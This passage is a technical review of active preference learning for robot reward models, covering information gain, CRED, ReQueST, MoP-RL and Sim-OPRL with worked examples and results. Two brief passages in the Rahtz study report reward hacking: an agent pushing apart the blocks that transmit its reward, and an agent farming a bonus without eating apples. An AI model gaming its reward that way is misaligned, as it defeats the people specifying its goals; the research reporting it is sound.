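Information gain corrects the flaw by subtracting the answerer's own uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is one bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. The information gain of a query is

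$$I=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]$$

where $p_w$ is the chance of answer A if the weights are $w$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_w$ over the belief. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answerer would hesitate even though they know what they want. A query therefore scores well if the answerer is fairly sure and the learner is not.

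| What the pair shows | Chance of A for the cautious and the hurried passenger | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging back or overtaking | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Overtaking in two nearly identical ways | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Driving normally or hitting a wall | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

For the useful question, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the answerer's is 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Using either score rules out a question that everyone answers the same way, but only information gain also rules out one that nobody can answer.

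Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 m/s. With volume removal, the robot could ask about 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, since that splits the range in half. Suppose the reward drops by 1 for every m/s away from the person's favourite speed. A Bradley–Terry answerer would then pick the better of 4.9 and 5.1 only about 55% of the time, so the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 m/s splits the range at the same point and has the same volume removal score, but it is easier to answer, and the answer gives about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

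Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, but it relies more heavily on the model of how people choose. If that model overestimates people's ability to notice small differences, the score will favour questions that are too hard for them.

A query can also let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person notices. The chance of picking A becomes $1/(1+e^{\delta+R_B-R_A})$, the chance of picking B is the same formula with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta=1$ and two equally good trajectories, the chances are 0.27 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.46 for "about equal". With this option, two identical trajectories no longer maximise volume removal. In their simulations, the option reduced wrong answers, and learning from the "about equal" answers was better than discarding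 them in three of four environments.

### When to stop asking

The system can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the gain of each question and end the session when even the best remaining question scores below zero. After the passenger has preferred hanging back once, another question of the same kind would gain only 0.21 bits. If the penalty for a question is 0.25 bits, the session ends there.

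The paper presents this rule as optimal, but its proof treats the later questions as a fixed list. In this example, the rule stops slightly too early. The second answer has an 18% chance of being B, which would return the belief to 50/50 and make a third question worth 0.53 bits. With that possibility included, the expected net gain from continuing is about 0.01 bits. The loss is small, so the rule is still a sensible default.

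### Whether people find the questions easier

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated environments: a simple linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated the answers. Information gain led to faster learning in every environment and to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early questions. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

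To save time, these simulations picked the best of 500,000 randomly generated queries instead of optimising the actions directly. Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct optimisation in three of the environments, and information gain again performed better. They left out the Fetch arm because searching over its 19 successive control inputs required too much computation.

In their user study, 15 people answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about the physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions. The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to make their answers more consistent,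 so their answers probably fit the assumed model better than ordinary users' answers would.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later article with the same lead author, reports the same advantage in the same environments. It appears to cover the same comparison, so it adds little independent confirmation.

### Searching for trajectories by guessing the reward

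Direct search gets harder as trajectories get longer, because there are more actions to set and most combinations look like aimless wandering. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) proposes CRED, which searches over reward functions instead. "Counterfactual" here means asking how the agent would behave if a particular reward were the true one, not editing steps.

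Take a delivery robot that must learn how its owner weighs distance against driving on grass, gravel, sand and brick. CRED composes one question as follows:

1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Keep a small subset that point in very different directions, as measured by cosine similarity. One might favour short routes and another might strongly penalise grass.
3. Train a policy, or run a planner, to maximise each of these reward functions, and record the route it takes.
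4. Compute the information gain for every pair of routes and keep the best pair.
5. Change the environment, repeat steps 1 to 4 there, and after a set number of environments show the answerer the best pair found in any of them.

The environment has to change because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. If the shortest route is paved all the way, a policy that avoids grass and a policy that ignores it take the same road. Comparing their trajectories therefore has zero information gain, however different their reward weights are. If part of the road is replaced with grass, the first policy goes around it and the second goes straight on.

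CRED picks the next environment by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the environments tried so far. The model predicts a score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each untried environment, and CRED next tries the one with the highest $\mu+\kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ sets how much to explore. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many variables, so for a 15-by-15 terrain grid, which has 225 cells, Tung and colleagues trained a neural network to compress whole maps into shorter codes and searched over the codes.

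### CRED's results on grids and street maps

The 2025 experiments used ten simulated users with different true weights. In GridWorld, Tung and colleagues trained the learner with questions about one map, or altered versions of it, and tested the learned reward on three others. For the street maps, they trained it on a made-up network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, with distance, travel time and elevation as features, and tested it on OpenStreetMap data from within 500 metres of a central point.

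One baseline applied information gain to random trajectories. Another, a stand-in for the usual training loop, trained a single policy on the average of the belief and took a random action 25% of the time. The table gives the average reward lost on the test maps after the last question, compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Source of the trajectories | GridWorld | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
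| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average belief | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Policy for the average belief, with altered environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| One policy per sampled reward, without altered environments | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

On GridWorld, CRED's advantage is statistically significant, and its policies chose the same action as the true-reward policy in 98% of states, compared with 92% or 93% for the others. It needed about 15 questions to converge, while random trajectories needed about 25 in the runs that converged. On the street maps, Tung and colleagues cite a 97% reduction in lost reward, but the loss fell from only 0.33% to 0.01%, and their table does not mark the difference as significant.

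Neither half of CRED beat random trajectories on its own. Random trajectories don't have to reach the goal, so they differ from each other more than sensible routes do. CRED seems to need both halves, because the sampled rewards supply different intentions and the altered map allows those intentions to produce different routes.

The comparison also favours CRED because it could ask about many maps before being tested on new ones, while the random trajectories came from a single map. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, address this by giving the baselines randomly altered environments too. Their three test tasks are landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and navigating streets with different surfaces.

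These tests measure accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for navigation, while the policy for the average belief levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either half of CRED made learning slower or less accurate in all three tasks. Random environments did worse than chosen ones, except that random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED in navigation.

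That exception makes the user study important, because random trajectories that are informative when a script answers the questions may confuse a person. Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with each method. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments and 0.51 with the average-belief policy. For navigation, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. People also rated CRED's questions easier, with a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other two methods. All these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories in the table task's correlations.

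However, the participants expressed assigned preferences rather than their own. Tung and colleagues told them to keep the cup away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and measured accuracy against weights the researchers had set. The study shows that people can communicate a simple, assigned preference in six well-chosen questions. It is weaker evidence about preferences that people have to work out while answering.

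### Learning the reward or learning what to do

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing, even though some of it may never affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the designer specify when two reward functions count as similar enough.

The designer supplies a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that is high when the two rewards agree in the respect that matters, for example when they rank the trajectories of the real robot in the same order. The method then chooses the query

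$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid Q,q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

For each possible answer $q$, the formula updates the belief as if that answer had been given, then measures how well two reward functions drawn from the updated belief would agree. The best query is the one after which the remaining candidate reward functions agree most, even if their weights still differ. Rearranging the formula lets the computer score every possible query with samples from the current belief, without drawing a new set for each hypothetical answer.

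Suppose the learner is unsure whether a person minds the arm scraping the door frame, and whether they mind it passing over a sink. It gives each a probability of 50%, independently of the other, and the building where the robot will work has no sinks. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, a question about either has an information gain of 0.53 bits, so the two questions tie on information gain. Suppose instead that questions are scored with an $f$ that is 0 if two rewards lead to the same behaviour in that building and −1 if they don't. After a question about the frame, two rewards drawn from the belief lead to different behaviour with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$. After a question about the sink, that probability is still 0.5. The expected scores are −0.18 and −0.5, so the method chooses the question about the frame.

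Ellis and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in three experiments where the training and deployment conditions differed. The first used a made-up problem with 15 features. In the second, they learned a reward for where a Sawyer robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then applied it to a different arm, a Jaco. In the third, they learned a reward for writing quality from Reddit comments about pets' health and applied it to comments about philosophy. Their method beat information gain in all three. In the Reddit experiment, though, the version built for one measure of agreement did worse on that measure than a version built for another, so matching the score to the final test isn't always best.

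They also report that, despite a 2019 claim by Bıyık and colleagues, nobody has a theoretical guarantee for choosing adaptive questions by information gain. Their own method has a guarantee only under a condition that common acquisition scores don't meet. The practical case for both methods therefore rests on experiments.

An older alternative, maximum regret, searches for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lose the most reward, and shows the best trajectory for each. It finds the optimal trajectory faster than information gain does, but it has to compute an optimal trajectory for each reward function it considers. Ellis and colleagues avoid this computation if the designer can supply examples of the behaviour expected at deployment.

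### Questions the current policy can use

When a neural-network policy improves gradually, queries can also go wrong by covering behaviour it no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and plotted which segments *PEBBLE* selected by ensemble disagreement. Many came from places that the current policy no longer visited. Answers about them could improve the reward model overall without helping the current policy improve, which may explain why selecting by disagreement often does little better than selecting at random.

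Their remedy is to select queries at random from only the last ten or so trajectories. The full method also takes half of the policy's training data from recent behaviour and cuts each answered segment into shorter labelled pieces. With scripted answers, it learned faster than *PEBBLE* on all six walking, running and standing tasks. It also tended to learn faster on three Meta-World tasks, though those results varied more between runs. The choice of queries helped by itself, but the full gain also required the change to the training data. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from older behaviour made the results worse.

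For query synthesis, this is a reason to avoid questions about situations the agent will never face, but not a reason to ask only about what the agent already does. If the arm has never touched the handle, its last ten trajectories contain nothing about pulling. Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a robot that is learning to grasp blocks and gets an answer about not harming people. The answer doesn't help with grasping, but a designer might well want the reward to cover harm before the robot can cause any.

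The right target depends on how the system turns a reward into behaviour. A route planner can find the best route for any new reward immediately, so its questions should cover the maps it will be used on. Training changes a neural-network policy in small steps, so most of its questions should be about behaviour close to its current behaviour, with some reserved for serious mistakes it might make later.

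### What the simulator and the features cost

CRED needs a policy for every sampled reward in every candidate environment, so ten rewards and 20 environments require 200 policies for one question. On a street map, a planner finds each route almost immediately, but if each policy took nearly five million simulated steps to train, as in *DAPPER*, one question would take about a billion steps. Tung and colleagues call this computation the main limitation and suggest training the policies in parallel, or training one policy that adapts quickly to new reward weights.

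The hand-chosen features are a more basic restriction. If a person dislikes the sound of a slamming door and no feature measures it, no question can reveal that preference. The learner will treat the answers as random error or attribute them to a feature that happens to vary with slamming, such as speed. Its uncertainty about the weights may still shrink, so low uncertainty is not evidence that the features are right.

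A neural network removes the need to choose features, but maintaining an exact belief over its millions of weights is infeasible. An ensemble roughly approximates that belief by treating each member as an equally likely reward function. In the earlier example of three reward models, predictions of 90%, 50% and 20% give an information gain of 0.27 bits, while predictions of 52%, 50% and 48% give less than 0.001. However, an optimiser searching for trajectories with high information gain will tend to find inputs on which the networks' predictions are erratic, including trajectories that no real agent would produce.

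The simulator has to start from any state the search proposes, accept arbitrary actions, and, for CRED, allow changes to the environment. Errors in the simulator also affect the questions. If the simulated door swings open at a touch, people will compare ways of touching it, and the learned reward will be of little use to a robot arm that has to open a door that sticks. Where no adequate simulator exists, the search has to run in a dynamics model learned from recorded data.

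## Composing questions inside a learned model of the environment

Without a simulator, a dynamics model can predict each next state. It is usually a neural network $f$ trained on recorded steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. Training minimises its total squared error:

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')}\big\|s'-f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

To make a new trajectory, the system gives the network a start state and an action, then repeatedly feeds the predicted state back in with the next action. The resulting sequence, called a rollout, can show an arm making a movement that no real arm has made.

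Composing queries in a learned dynamics model loosens the main restriction on choosing them from a pool, which is that the whole trajectory must already have been recorded. The model only needs recordings of the separate steps. If one recording shows the gripper reaching the handle, and another begins with the gripper on the handle and shows a pull, the network can predict an approach followed by a pull. If no recording contains a pull, the network still outputs a next state, but that prediction is unreliable.

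Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each step adds a 1 mm error in a random direction, the predicted gripper position is off by about 7 mm after 50 steps. If the errors are all in the same direction, it is off by 50 mm, which is enough to miss the handle. Searching for the best question makes these errors more of a problem, because a wrong prediction can easily score higher than any correct one.

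### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, set out a complete procedure for building queries this way. They call it ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation:

1. Record trajectories without any labels, for example by taking random actions, and fit a generative model to them.
2. For each of four acquisition scores, search for the trajectory with the highest score.
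3. Have the user label every step of those four trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels, and return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with its outputs.
5. Deploy an agent that plans its actions with the learned dynamics and the learned reward.

The generative model has two parts, a distribution over start states and a dynamics model that assigns a probability to each possible next state. Multiplying these probabilities gives a measure of how realistic a trajectory is:

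$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

When the states are images, a second network compresses each frame into a short code, and the search runs over codes instead of pixels.

The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers. Each class has a fixed reward, and a step's predicted reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probability of each class. In one task, good steps are worth 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe therefore gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

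The four acquisition scores target different kinds of mistake in the reward model. The last column of the table describes the clips they produced in Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

| Score | What it can reveal | Clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the classifiers | Labels likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
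| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour that is rare in recordings | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Gaps in the data, while uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stands still |

The disagreement score is the average KL divergence between each classifier's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. Reddy and colleagues mention information gain, which they call mutual information, as an alternative they did not try. For the label of a single step, however, the two formulas are identical if the ensemble is used to represent the belief.

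For each score $J$, the search then solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

The second term penalises unrealistic trajectories. Suppose a trajectory where the gripper passes through a closed door has a score of 2 and a log-probability of −50, while an ordinary attempt has a score of 1.2 and a log-probability of −10. With $\lambda=0$, the search picks the impossible trajectory. With $\lambda=0.1$, the totals are −3 and 0.2, so it picks the ordinary one. The best value of $\lambda$ differed across tasks. In the strictest setting, the search chooses only the start state and the actions, and the dynamics model generates the rest of the trajectory.

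### What ReQueST's three tasks tested

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could only use behaviour from the training environment in their queries. One followed the policy that maximised the current learned reward, as in the usual training loop, and the other acted at random. All the methods started with a few labelled demonstrations of mediocre quality, except on a digit-recognition task, which had nothing to demonstrate.

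In a navigation task on a small square map, the goal is near the lower left corner and a trap is near the upper right. During training the agent starts at the lower left, so the baselines rarely came near the trap. In the test it starts at the upper right and has to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, while the baselines' reward models detected none and their agents failed 75% of the time.

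The queries on this map also show how the scores work together. In the demonstrations, moving up and to the right led to the goal, so the first reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The search for high predicted reward therefore proposed positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral. A few queries later, the high-reward proposals clustered in the goal, the low-reward ones in the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges of both.

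But this task did not test a learned dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, limited each query to a single step, and set $\lambda$ to zero, so the search could place the agent directly inside the trap, wherever it had started. They describe the task as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries ought to work best. In the digit-recognition task, which had a similar design, the baseline could ask only about images of the digits 5 to 9, while the test used 0 to 4 and the generative model had seen all ten. When the navigation and digit tests used the same conditions as training, ReQueST matched the baselines or did worse.

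Car Racing is the better evidence for learned dynamics, because the network learned them from recordings and the training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST's agent earned more reward than either baseline's, mainly because the baselines' queries were too similar to one another and rarely showed the car off the road. ReQueST's clips lasted 50 steps. At first the search produced clips that nobody could have understood, even with a heavy penalty on unrealistic ones, so Reddy and colleagues started every clip from a real recorded frame and made it follow the dynamics model.

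To test whether the scores helped, they also drew queries at random from the same generative model. Random queries led to a clearly worse agent in Car Racing and to slower learning in the other two tasks. When they removed one score at a time, removing the low-reward score did the most damage in Car Racing, while removing the disagreement score hurt in the other two. The novelty score helped with digits at first, but later it led to wasted questions about images much like earlier ones.

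Every user in these experiments was a script that knew the true reward and labelled individual steps, so a 50-step clip received 50 labels and required no credit assignment. ReQueST shows how to find useful clips, but it provides no evidence that a person's choice between two such clips would teach the reward model which steps mattered. It also scores trajectories one at a time, so a system that asks for comparisons would need an extra rule for pairing them.

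### Tests with human labellers

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors instead of scripts. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them transmits its reward and moving them would corrupt the signal.

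Twenty contractors first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours while trying to stay safe. This gave 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, for training a dynamics model that predicts video. Training it took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. To train the reward model, one contractor spent eight hours labelling 500 clips of random actions inside the dynamics model. The system then searched for 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, and labelling those took another two hours.

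The labels were reward sketches. As a clip played, the contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent came closer to an apple and dropped to the minimum near a hazard. Like the scripted labels, a sketch gives every frame a value, so the person does the credit assignment by hand. Based on the hours above, this took up to a minute per clip, and a clip of 50 frames covers less than a second of play. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only a few seconds to compare two clips, but each comparison provided a single choice instead of 50 values.

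In the arena with the cliff, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A random agent ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by contractors during the initial exploration. In the arena with the blocks, only ReQueST's agents could do the task. The standard agent instead learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high.

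Rahtz and colleagues also removed the accidents from the recordings and repeated the procedure. The agent was about as safe as before, although its dynamics model had never been trained on a fall. The contractors' curves dropped even when the agent was only close to the edge, so it could learn to keep its distance. This works only if people can see the agent getting close to danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor becomes unsafe the moment its fingers open, and no recording of safe behaviour shows it almost dropping the cup.

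The agent did worse with the original good, unsafe and neutral labels, barely eating one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A learned environment doesn't by itself improve the first questions, because random actions that rarely reach the goal in the real arena rarely reach it in the predicted one either.

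Many of the remaining failures came from the video. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of sight in the first frame, the dynamics model placed them arbitrarily. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero when they couldn't see what was happening, which marks confusion as neutral behaviour. In a comparison, "can't tell" would be a more accurate answer.

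The sketches peaked just in front of an apple, so an agent that followed them would have stood there without eating. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon afterwards fell below 0.1, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus without eating, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. A reward model that took several frames as input could have recognised eating directly.

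### Comparing plans that a robot has not carried out

Step labels and sketches avoid the credit assignment problem. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) asked for comparisons instead in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Their method, MoP-RL, takes its queries from the planning a model-based agent already does.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method. From the current state, it draws a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the learned rewards along the way. It keeps the few sequences with the highest totals, draws a new batch from a distribution fitted to them, and repeats. After the last round, the robot takes the first action of the average plan and starts planning again from the next state.

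Most planners discard the sequences they reject, but MoP-RL saves a sample of sequences from every planning round at one randomly chosen moment in each episode. If a robot arm is in front of a door, the first round might contain aimless waving, a middle round some touches of the handle, and the last round several ways of pulling it. The system then computes the information gain for pairs of these rollouts, using an ensemble of reward models to represent uncertainty about the reward, and asks about the pairs with the highest gain. It includes the early rounds because the plans in the last one can be too similar to compare.

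Both rollouts in a pair begin in the same state, which makes them easier to compare. The last round also shows which behaviour the current reward model scores highly. If that behaviour is slamming into the handle, a person can flag this before the robot tries it.

Demonstrations can provide some comparisons without anyone answering queries. Liu and colleagues train a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, then run it inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random action mixed in, so the robot never has to make the resulting mistakes. They assume that less randomness means better behaviour, and label the less random trajectory in each pair as preferred.

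The table compares MoP-RL with PEBBLE on three tasks. On each task, both methods received the same number of preference queries. The table counts attempts in the environment, separating initial exploration from attempts made while learning the reward.

| Task and number of queries | Method | Exploration | Later attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 | *PEBBLE* | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
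| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL with 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% success |
| Maze with images, 1,000 | *PEBBLE* | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| | MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% success |
| Robot scratching an itch, 80 | *PEBBLE* | 150 | 100 | Average reward −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Average reward −26.9 |

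Liu and colleagues emphasise the later attempts, where MoP-RL needs far fewer than *PEBBLE*. But on the first maze, MoP-RL needs 1,030 attempts in total, compared with 350 for *PEBBLE*, so *PEBBLE* would suit a single user better. The learned dynamics help when several people want different behaviour from the same robot. If both methods reuse their exploration and every user needs the same number of later attempts, the totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL's is lower from the sixth onwards. On the maze with images, MoP-RL's total is lower even for one user, but *PEBBLE* was built for compact states and had to be adapted.

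The evidence is limited in other ways. The success rates come from 16 attempts and the itch results from four. A script answered the queries without mistakes and skipped pairs whose rewards were too close. MoP-RL was never tested with recorded queries in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the synthesised queries and how much from planning with a model.

MoP-RL also lacks a penalty for predictions that leave the recorded data. It even gives its planner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, where the dynamics model is least reliable, and it doesn't retrain that model on the robot's new experience. This may be tolerable when the robot can act and correct its plan at the next step, but such correction isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

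### Working from recordings alone

In intensive care, for example, a hospital may hold thousands of treatment records but can't let a learning algorithm experiment on patients. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this situation with a method called Sim-OPRL. It learns the dynamics from the records and asks an expert to compare predicted trajectories:

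1. Train five dynamics models, each on a different random resampling of the recorded data.
2. Train five reward models in the same way on the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned dynamics to maximise that model's reward, minus a penalty for uncertain predictions.
4. Generate ten rollouts of each policy.
5. Find the two rollouts from different policies whose comparison the reward models disagree about most, ask the expert, and return to step 2.

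The penalty in step 3 depends on how much the dynamics models' predictions differ. Suppose one model gives the door a 90% chance of opening after a pull and another gives it 60%. Their predictions differ by 0.3 for each of the two outcomes, "opens" and "stays shut", or 0.6 in total. Sim-OPRL multiplies this total by the largest possible reward and by a weight. With a largest reward of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for the pull. This steers the policy towards plans whose outcomes the models predict similarly.

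To illustrate the disagreement in step 5, suppose the five reward models' estimates of rollout A's chance of winning range from 20% to 90%. The pair's score is the difference, 0.7. The queries are pessimistic about dynamics but optimistic about reward, since each candidate reward function gets a policy that pursues it in full. The final policy is pessimistic about both, because it maximises the average predicted reward minus a penalty for each kind of disagreement.

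The procedure resembles CRED's, but CRED can alter its simulated environment, while Sim-OPRL has to stay near its recordings. Sim-OPRL also avoids questions that are unlikely to affect behaviour. For example, if none of the five policies makes the arm hit its own base, the expert never has to judge such a collision.

### What the theorem removes and what it keeps

Pace and colleagues compare Sim-OPRL with choosing pairs from the recordings, and prove an upper limit on how much worse than optimal the final policy can be. For recorded pairs, the limit is

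$$\underbrace{H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{error from the dynamics}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\alpha\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{error from the reward}}$$

$H$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $N_o$ the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ the number of answered queries. $L_T$ and $L_R$ grow with the complexity of the models, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 if the pairs are random and can be smaller if the system picks uncertain ones. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a nearly certain answer reveals about the size of a reward gap.

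$C_T$ and $C_R$ measure coverage. $C_T$ is large if a dynamics model that fits the recordings could still be badly wrong in the states the best policy visits. $C_R$ is large if the reward models' estimates are much less certain for the best policy's trajectories than for the recorded ones. For example, if no recorded patient received the best treatment, comparisons between recorded patients may leave its value unclear.

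For Sim-OPRL, the second term shrinks to $2\kappa\sqrt{c_R L_R/N_p}$. Both $C_R$ and $\alpha$ disappear because the queries come from candidate policies, which with high probability include the best policy available under the learned dynamics. The error falls only with the square root of the number of answers, so the saving in answers can be large. If $C_R$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 1, recorded pairs need nine times as many answers to reach the same limit.

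No number of answers about reward can reduce the first term, which also affects how many answers are needed. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss and $\epsilon_T$ the part due to the dynamics, the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, lowering $\epsilon_T$ from 18 to 10 cuts the queries by a factor of 25. If $\epsilon_T$ is above 20, the theorem doesn't guarantee reaching the target. Someone with a poor dynamics model should therefore spend money on more recordings before more answers.

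The formula is more useful for explanation than for planning a budget. With the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if trajectory rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5. The proof uses one pair of policies to describe all the answered queries, although the algorithm keeps changing the pair as the reward models improve. An ensemble of five networks only approximates the confidence sets that the theorem assumes.

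### How many questions it saved

Pace and colleagues counted the queries each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rival offline method picked the recorded pair on which its reward models' predictions differed most. For reference, they also included an online method that could run its candidate policies in the real environment. The figures are means over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

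| Environment | Uncertain pairs from recordings | Sim-OPRL | Online reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Gridworld | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| MiniGrid, four rooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer queries than the competing method in every environment, but the reduction varied widely. It was more than sevenfold in the Star MDP, but that is a small made-up problem with a handful of states, so the result is weak evidence about robots. On the two grid tasks and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Sim-OPRL needed between a fifth and a third fewer queries. On the sepsis task, which simulates how patients respond to treatment, it needed about a third as many queries as the competing method.

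The gap between Sim-OPRL and the online method fits the theorem. The online method keeps improving its dynamics model while it learns the reward, and on sepsis it needed a third of Sim-OPRL's queries. The comparison is not exact, because Pace and colleagues had to modify the published online algorithm, which was impractical to run. They also found that removing the penalty for uncertain dynamics or shrinking the set of recordings made Sim-OPRL worse.

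All the answers came from the true reward function, so no clinician had to judge a predicted patient. Pace and colleagues point out that synthetic patients could be an advantage where access to real records is restricted. But a doctor might be puzzled by an implausible combination of blood pressure and heart rate, or refuse to answer, whereas the reward function can score it as easily as a plausible one. The saving in queries should carry over to human judges only if they find predicted trajectories about as easy to judge as recorded ones, which the experiment doesn't test.

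An answer about a predicted trajectory can be useful even if the prediction is wrong. If the network wrongly predicts that pulling a door opens it, a person who prefers the open door still correctly reports what they want. The answer does harm if the person judges the action by what would really happen, because it then contradicts the outcome shown. It also does harm if the state shown could never occur, because it trains the reward model on a state the agent will never visit.

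Sim-OPRL also does little for credit assignment, although it is good at choosing trajectories that matter for the final decision. Two policies trained on different rewards tend to act differently from the first step, so one answer changes the estimated reward of nearly every step in both rollouts. Finding out which step decided a comparison would require two trajectories that differ in fewer places.

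### World models in recent work

A method can use a modern world model and still draw its queries from recorded trajectories. *UBP2* (2026) trains ensembles of dynamics and reward models on top of TD-MPC2, an established world-model method, and plans with them. For its queries, it ranks pairs of trajectories from the whole replay buffer, favouring those that combine a high predicted preference with uncertain reward. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses people's reasons as well as their choices.

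*RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to reduce errors in the dynamics model, which preferences about reward can't do. The labeller compares two predicted transitions and picks the one closer to what really happens. With 1,600 labels, the method reduced both the prediction error and the uncertainty of world models already trained on other data.

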